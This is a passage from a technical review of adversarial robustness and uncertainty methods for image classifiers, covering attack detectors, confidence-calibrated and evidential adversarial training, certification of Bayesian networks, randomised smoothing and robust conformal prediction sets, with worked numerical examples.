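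On Tiny ImageNet, AEGIS had an AUC of 96.1% for FGSM, 94.2% for PGD, and 91.0% for attacks that paste a conspicuous patch onto the picture. The evidential network seems to help, since replacing it with an ordinary one lowered the overall AUC from 92.1% to 85.8%.

The attacks that Boughdiri and colleagues report target the image classifier, not the detector, although they say they assume a white-box attacker. In Carlini and Wagner's terms, this attacker has zero knowledge of the defence, which is the easiest case for a detector. The "zero-day" test, where the AUC was 86.5%, combined PGD with rotation and scaling. This combination was new to AEGIS but wasn't designed to evade it. Attacks made on other networks, where the AUC was between 88.2% and 91.2%, didn't target the detector either. Boughdiri and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks remain a risk.

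Results from earlier detectors are good reason to expect a large drop. Two of the methods that Carlini and Wagner tested trained a network to recognise attacked pictures, much as SemantiGAN does. On MNIST, these caught at least 98% of attacks that did not account for them. An attacker who did account for them succeeded every time, and the total change to the picture was only about 10% larger.

The measurements on altered copies may be harder to evade, but an attacker could try an approach similar to the attack on dropout. They could draw many random flips, blurs and crops and look for one perturbation that gives the same confident wrong label in all of them, which would keep the label stable and the entropy low. Two of the five measurements compare internal features, and the attacker could add loss terms to keep those close to normal. JPEG compression has no useful gradient, but the attacker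 could use an approximation, as in the adaptive attack on MeanSparse.

Boughdiri and colleagues say they trained AEGIS's evidential network only on unaltered pictures, yet it is supposed to sort pictures into six classes, five of which are kinds of attack. A network can't learn to tell five attacks apart without seeing examples of them, so the description must be incomplete or wrong. Another team would have to find out how the network was trained before it could rebuild the detector and attack it properly.

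## What is gained by training or certifying uncertainty against attack?

The Bayesian networks that Feng and colleagues defeated had not been trained on attacked images. Some defenders have since added that training, and others have tried to prove limits on what an attacker can do. These defences differ in what the classifier should do when an attacker alters an image, such as a photograph of a frog. In one kind, it should still answer "frog". In another, it should decline to answer if its label would be wrong. In a third, it returns a set of labels, such as "frog or deer", which should contain the true one.

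The last two aims are easy to meet in a useless way. A classifier that always refuses never gives a wrong label, and a set of all ten CIFAR-10 labels always contains the correct one. Results for refusals therefore mean little without the share of images the classifier still labels, and results for label sets mean little without the size of the sets.

### Adversarial training for a Bayesian network

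In 2019, Xuanqing Liu and colleagues applied adversarial training to a Bayesian network. Their method, Adv-BNN, uses variational inference. Apart from a scaling factor on the last term, it minimises

E( max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of E_w( L(f(x + δ; w), y) ) ) + KL( q(w) ‖ prior ).

Here q(w) is the learned distribution over the weights w. The first term is adversarial training with randomly drawn weights, and the second keeps q(w) close to the prior.

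Liu and colleagues reported that Adv-BNN, their adversarially trained Bayesian network, was 14 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than a network with ordinary adversarial training, under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.035, or about 9/255. Later that year, Roland Zimmermann adjusted the attack to allow for the network's random weights and found no strong evidence that Adv-BNN was more robust than its non-Bayesian counterpart. The 14 points may therefore reflect only how hard it is to attack a network whose weights change between runs.

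### Training the network to be unsure

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, or CCAT, aims for refusals. David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele introduced it in 2020. CCAT trains the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows, not to keep giving the correct label. For an attacked picture with K possible labels, the target probability of the correct label is

λ + (1 − λ)/K, with λ = (1 − max |δᵢ| / ε)^ρ.

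With ten labels and ρ = 10, the target probability for the correct label is 41% when the perturbation uses a tenth of the budget, 15% when it uses a quarter, and 10% when it uses all of it. The other labels share the rest equally, so at the full budget all ten have the same target. During training, PGD searches for the perturbation that makes the network most confident in a wrong label. Half of each batch is unaltered pictures with their ordinary labels.

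The trained classifier rejects a picture when its highest probability falls below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier still accepts 99% of the unaltered pictures it labels correctly.

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) trains a network to give low-confidence predictions at the edge of the allowed perturbation, in the hope that confidence will stay low beyond it. Stutz and colleagues trained only with a limit on the change to each pixel value, but reported better robustness than ordinary adversarial training against larger perturbations and against attacks with other kinds of limit. CCAT was also more accurate on unaltered images. They tested it with attacks that maximised confidence in the wrong label, which is the right objective for attacking this defence.

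The gain over adversarial training depends on whether a refusal is acceptable. CCAT is not designed to recover the correct label of a strongly perturbed image, so its robust accuracy should be poor by the usual measure, which counts a refusal as a failure. An attacker can also use a faint perturbation to make the classifier refuse to answer.

### Evidential Adversarial Training

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, July 2026) proposed Evidential Adversarial Training (EV-AT), a method that aims for both correct labels and justified refusals. It uses an evidential network, which outputs a Dirichlet parameter αₖ for each label k. The predicted probability of label k is αₖ/S, where S is the sum of these parameters.

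The method minimises

E( L_EV(α, y) + β · D(log α, log α′) ),

where α comes from the unaltered picture and α′ from the attacked one. The first term is an evidential loss on the unaltered picture, with the usual penalty for wrong evidence. D measures how far the attack has moved the parameters, using a variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence called IKL, and β is 20. PGD chooses the perturbation that makes D as large as possible, so the training attack targets the evidence directly. The structure is that of TRADES, with Dirichlet parameters in place of ordinary scores.

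Sournac and colleagues justify the logarithm with a bound. If an attack changes each log αₖ by at most ρ, each label's probability changes by at most a factor of e^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1 that factor is 1.22, so a probability of 60% stays between 49% and 73%. The bound is correct, but training does not guarantee a small ρ for any particular picture, because it only makes ρ small for the attacks that PGD finds.

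Surprisingly, the refusal rule does not depend on the total evidence S. Sournac and colleagues define it by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, so parameters of 10 and 2 get the same uncertainty score as parameters of 100 and 20.

### Does EV-AT rank its mistakes better?

Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT with six other methods, training each from three random starting points. Their main measure, AUGRC, describes how well refusals would work across all possible thresholds. To calculate it, they reject the most uncertain pictures first, count the remaining wrong answers at each stage as a share of all pictures, and average those shares. A classifier that gets 40% of pictures wrong has an AUGRC of 8 if it is least certain about its mistakes, 20 if its uncertainty is random, and 32 if it is most certain about them.

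AUGRC improves when the classifier makes fewer mistakes or ranks them better. The AUC in the last column below measures only how well the classifier ranks wrong answers above right ones. The results are for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with basic data augmentation.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | AUGRC, ordinary (lower is better) | AUGRC, AutoAttack (lower is better) | AUC, AutoAttack (%) |
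|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 85.11 | 51.63 | 2.79 | 12.32 | 97.49 |
| PGD training with AWP | 85.28 | 53.57 | 2.96 | 11.64 | 96.56 |
| TRADES | 84.53 | 52.92 | 3.83 | 12.82 | 93.01 |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.89 | 55.85 | 3.58 | 11.26 | 93.88 |
| IKL-AT | 85.04 | 56.18 | 3.48 | 11.27 | 93.21 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 84.97 | 50.35 | 3.67 | 14.03 | 93.19 |
| EV-AT | 88.16 | 55.38 | 2.20 | 10.70 | 96.98 |

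IKL-AT matches ordinary scores where EV-AT matches evidence, and both also use adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). TRADES-EMFF is an earlier method with evidential parts.

The table supports one of the paper's main claims, that higher robust accuracy does not guarantee better uncertainty. IKL-AT is 4.6 points more accurate under attack than PGD training, but worse at ranking its mistakes.

EV-AT has the best AUGRC. Its advantage over plain PGD training comes from making fewer mistakes, since it doesn't rank attacked pictures any better. It is about three points more accurate than IKL-AT on ordinary pictures and ranks its mistakes better, but it is slightly less accurate under AutoAttack. With two other kinds of data augmentation, EV-AT's AutoAttack accuracy was 0.6 points above IKL-AT's in one case and 0.05 points below it in the other. Sournac and colleagues describe EV-AT as more robust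 partly because their summary measure averages ordinary and attacked accuracy.

AutoAttack is also an easy test of ranking, because its standard code returns the original picture when all four attacks fail. The right answers therefore come from untouched pictures and the wrong ones from attacked pictures. PGD with 100 steps alters every picture, and refusals worked less well against it. For plain PGD training with another form of augmentation, AUGRC worsened from 12.20 under AutoAttack to 15.54 under PGD, even though PGD is the weaker attack.

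EV-AT's lead shrank in that test, where every method used entropy as its uncertainty score. Its AUGRC was 13.14, compared with 13.41 for TRADES with AWP, and 13.16 compared with 13.28 under a different augmentation. EV-AT beat plain PGD training by at least two points in both cases, but established methods without evidential networks achieve most of that improvement.

None of the reported attacks tried to evade EV-AT's refusal rule. PGD+, which first changes the label and then lowers the uncertainty, would be an obvious test. EV-AT may do better against it than the Bayesian networks did, since its training limits how far an attack can move the evidence.

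The ablations give a mixed picture of the evidential parts:

- Replacing the evidential loss on unaltered pictures with the usual classification loss lowered ordinary accuracy from 86.88% to 83.89% and AutoAttack accuracy from 56.15% to 55.23%. It also worsened the average AUGRC from 6.67 to 7.88.
- Replacing the attack on the evidence with an ordinary attack on the label improved the average AUGRC slightly, to 6.38.
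- Removing AWP lowered AutoAttack accuracy to 49.97%.

The evidential loss therefore seems useful, but the special training attack does not. AWP, which is not an evidential method, contributes more to robust accuracy than the loss does.

EV-AT takes little extra computation. One pass through the training data took 363 seconds, compared with 354 for IKL-AT and 545 for TRADES with AWP, and the trained network classifies an image in a single forward pass. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller network trained with EV-AT reached 18.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 18.46% for IKL-AT, and its accuracy on ordinary images was three percentage points higher.

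### One weight that can stop the learning

Evidential training depends heavily on the penalty for wrong evidence. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, December 2025) traces this problem to pictures for which the network has almost no evidence. When the evidence for every label is close to zero, the gradient of the usual evidential loss is also close to zero, so the network learns almost nothing from the picture even though it is labelled.

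Suppose a network computes evidence as the exponential of its scores, a common choice, and finds evidence of only 0.001 for each of 100 labels in a picture. The gradient for the correct label's score is then about −0.001. In an ordinary network that gave every label the same probability, the gradient would be −0.99, nearly a thousand times as strong. A heavy penalty on evidence for wrong labels pushes more pictures into the low-evidence state.

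Yet the penalty also makes the network unsure about attacked pictures. When Pandey and colleagues attacked networks trained on CIFAR-100 without the penalty, the networks stayed confident as the attacks grew stronger. A larger penalty raised uncertainty but lowered accuracy. At a penalty weight of 1.0, a standard evidential network's accuracy on unattacked pictures dropped to 34.3%.

They then tried adversarial training on CIFAR-100 with weights of 0.1 and 1.0, using single-step FGSM with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The networks learned poorly, and the results were sensitive to the weight. They restored learning by adding a term that raises the correct label's score when evidence is scarce. With a weight of 1.0, the same term kept accuracy at about 70% in the test without attacks.

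FGSM is too weak an attack to show how robust the repaired networks are, but the finding matters for EV-AT, which uses the same kind of penalty with a weight of at most 0.1. Sournac and colleagues also found that accuracy under AutoAttack was highest at intermediate weights. Anyone who applies EV-AT to a new image dataset will probably need to retune the weight.

### Estimating how many sampled networks fail

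All the results so far depend on the attacks that researchers tried. A certificate covers every perturbation within the budget, including those that no known attack would find. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) took an early statistical approach to Bayesian neural networks in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, asking how likely it is that a network drawn from the posterior can be fooled by an image close to a given picture.

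A single draw of the weights is an ordinary network, which existing verification programs can check. Cardelli and colleagues therefore draw a network, check it, record whether it passed, and repeat. The share that pass estimates the probability of robustness. To keep the estimate within θ of the truth, with a chance of at most γ of being further off, it is enough to draw

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

networks. With θ and γ both at 0.075, that means 292. If 263 of the 292 pass, the estimate is 90%, and the true figure is very likely to lie between about 82.5% and 97.5%. When nearly all or nearly none pass, a tighter formula allows the test to stop after fewer than 200.

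The statistics are sound, but the method used to check each sampled network limits what the estimate can show. Full verification was practical only for a network with one hidden layer of 512 units that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, and only when the perturbation was confined to one small part of the digit. For all ten digits, and for a network with about 4.3 million weights that distinguished two kinds of traffic sign, Cardelli and colleagues checked each sampled network with FGSM or PGD. Those estimates measure how often these two known attacks fail, so they don't rule out success by other attacks. Each picture took about 120 seconds on average.

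The estimate also concerns individual networks, whereas a Bayesian classifier averages their predictions. Suppose brightening a pixel fools one network and darkening it fools another. Both networks count as failures, even if neither change fools their average. The method is more useful for comparing ways of approximating the posterior. As the budget grew, the probability of robustness fell gradually with HMC but dropped abruptly from 1 to 0 with dropout, as if every dropout draw were nearly the same network.

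### Training a Bayesian network for a certificate

Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, certified the average prediction itself. They changed the likelihood, the part of Bayes' rule that rewards weights for fitting the training pictures. Their robust likelihood is

p(y | x, w) = λ · p_y(x; w) + (1 − λ) · min over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of p_y(x + δ; w),

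where p_y is the probability that a network with weights w gives the correct label, and λ is 0.25. Suppose one set of weights gives the correct label 90% on the original picture but 20% after the worst perturbation, and another gives it 80% and 70%. The ordinary likelihood favours the first set. The robust likelihood is 0.375 for the first and 0.725 for the second, so the posterior shifts towards the more stable weights.

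Finding the true minimum is impractical for most networks. Interval bound propagation instead computes a lower bound by tracking the range of values that each unit could take. If a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, the inputs are 0.5 and 0.3, and an attack can change each by up to 0.1, the output must lie between 0.4 and 1.0. The method passes these ranges from layer to layer. They are often too wide because the method treats units as independent. If two units both equal x, their difference is always zero, but when x can change by up to 0.1, the method gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2.

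After training, Wicker and colleagues compute these ranges for each sampled network and average them. The classifier is safe on a picture if the lowest possible average probability of the correct label exceeds the highest possible average for every other label. With two labels and three networks whose lower bounds for the correct label are 90%, 70% and 40%, the average is at least about 67%, so the label is certified even though the third network might misclassify the picture on its own.

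| Pictures | Budget | Network | Best certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 (about 26/255) | One hidden layer of 512 units | About 75% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 (about 26/255) | One hidden layer of 512 units | About 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | Two convolutional layers and a hidden layer | About 50% |

The main text and the supplement give different sizes for the CIFAR-10 network. One lists two convolutional layers of 32 filters and 512 hidden units, and the other lists layers of 16 and 32 filters and 100 hidden units. Both sizes are very small, and the network's accuracy on unattacked images was only about 60%.

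These certificates require special training. On MNIST, networks trained on PGD attacks labelled around 80% of attacked digits correctly, but their certified accuracy was zero. The ranges may simply be too wide, so an attacker couldn't necessarily fool the networks on every digit. Wicker and colleagues also found that networks trained with HMC and the ordinary likelihood resisted PGD, but warned that another attack might still succeed. Feng and colleagues later re-tested similar networks and broke them.

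Certification clearly adds a guarantee that adversarial training lacks, but it is less clear that the Bayesian part adds anything. Wicker and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 result as comparable to the best for non-Bayesian networks at the time, and the small network on RobustBench with 32.24% proven accuracy achieves it against perturbations eight times as large as theirs.

The training seemed to improve uncertainty about unfamiliar pictures. With the ordinary likelihood, the CIFAR-10 networks were more confident about house numbers than about animals and vehicles. The robust likelihood reversed this for two of the three training methods. But nobody had attacked the house numbers, so the result is only weak evidence of how the networks would respond to house numbers deliberately altered to look familiar.

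### Voting on noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can certify much larger networks, because it needs only their answers. The classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every value, labels each copy, and returns the most common label. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can shift the vote only by a limited amount. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the winning label cannot change if the total size of the perturbation is below

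R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Here p_A is a lower limit on the winning label's share of the vote, p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

If σ is 0.25, p_A is 90% and p_B is 10%, then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and the certified radius is 0.32. No perturbation with a total size below 0.32 can change the answer. Gradient masking doesn't affect this guarantee, because the proof doesn't involve an attack.

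The classifier estimates the shares from a sample, so it allows for chance and abstains if the vote is too close. If 520 of 1,000 copies get the label "frog", the true share could be as low as about 47% at 99.9% confidence. "Frog" might then lose a larger vote, so the classifier gives no answer. This refusal has a precise justification, but it indicates a close vote rather than tampering, and an attacker may be able to cause such a refusal.

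Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for perturbations with a total size (L2 norm) below 0.5. That was a major advance in scale, but such perturbations are small per value. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 values, so a perturbation of size 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each by about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale. On CIFAR-10, the radius of 0.32 in the example corresponds to about 1.5 steps per value.

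Using more noisy copies doesn't solve this, because even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ. Covering every perturbation within 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires a radius of 1.74, so σ must be at least 0.46, nearly half the full brightness range. Noise that strong also hides much of the picture from the classifier.

### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The defender sets aside labelled pictures for calibration and gives each a score, for example 1 minus the probability the classifier gives its true label. With 999 calibration pictures and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. For a new picture, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

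The method works with any classifier, though a poor one will produce large sets. It assumes that new pictures come from the same source as the calibration pictures, and an attack breaks this assumption. An attacker can raise the true label's score above the threshold, which removes the label from the set.

The repair is to find out how far an attack could raise a score and increase the threshold by that amount. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and no perturbation within the budget can raise a score by more than 0.10. The new threshold is 0.90. For a picture with five possible labels, the set grows from two to three:

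| Probability | Score | In the set at 0.80 | In the set at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.22 | 0.78 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.13 | 0.87 | No | Yes |
| 0.07 | 0.93 | No | No |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | No | No |

The third label could be the true one, because its score may have been as low as 0.77 before the attack, and the original set would then have included it. For at least 90% of pictures, the true label's score is 0.80 or less before an attack and 0.90 or less under attack, so the larger sets still contain the true label at least 90% of the time.

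### What robust sets cost

It is difficult to prove a limit, such as 0.10, on how far an attack can raise the score. In 2022, Asaf Gendler and colleagues obtained one from randomised smoothing. They average the score over many noisy copies of the image and apply Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, to the average. A perturbation of total size δ can then raise the result by at most δ/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With δ = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, that limit is 0.5. A threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.84 on the new scale, so the defender raises it to 1.34, which corresponds to an average score of 0.91.

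In 2024, Ge Yan, Yaniv Romano and Tsui-Wei Weng pointed out that the guarantee's proof requires the exact average over all possible noise, but a computer can average only a finite number of noisy copies. Once they allowed for that error, the sets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet contained every label, which made them useless. They then changed the scores and the training, which made the sets smaller by factors of up to 4.36, 5.46 and 16.9. The largest reductions leave about 2.3 labels out of 10, 18 out of 100 and 59 out of 1,000.

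Whether such sets are useful depends on the task. Two or three candidates could help a person checking the picture, but 59 probably wouldn't. The budget on the two CIFAR collections was a total change of 0.125, or about 0.6/255 per value if spread evenly, so even these sets protect only against very faint attacks.

Linus Jeary and colleagues (2024) used verification programs instead of noise. Their method can bound the scores either for each new picture or once, on the calibration pictures. The second option leaves classification as fast as before. The method also handles per-value limits directly. They reported smaller sets than earlier robust methods, but verification is practical only for fairly small networks.

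Work from 2025 has reduced the computation further. Soroush Zargarbashi and colleagues showed that one noisy copy of each picture can be enough, where earlier methods needed around 100, because their method certifies the whole procedure rather than each score. Thomas Massena and colleagues used networks designed to limit how much the output can change for a given change in the input, which limits the score without sampling. They reported smaller sets and faster computation on collections as large as ImageNet.

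The 90% is an average over pictures, so a robust set can still leave out the true label much more often for some classes than for others. The guarantee also doesn't limit the size of the set. An attacker who can't remove "frog" from it may still be able to add several other labels.
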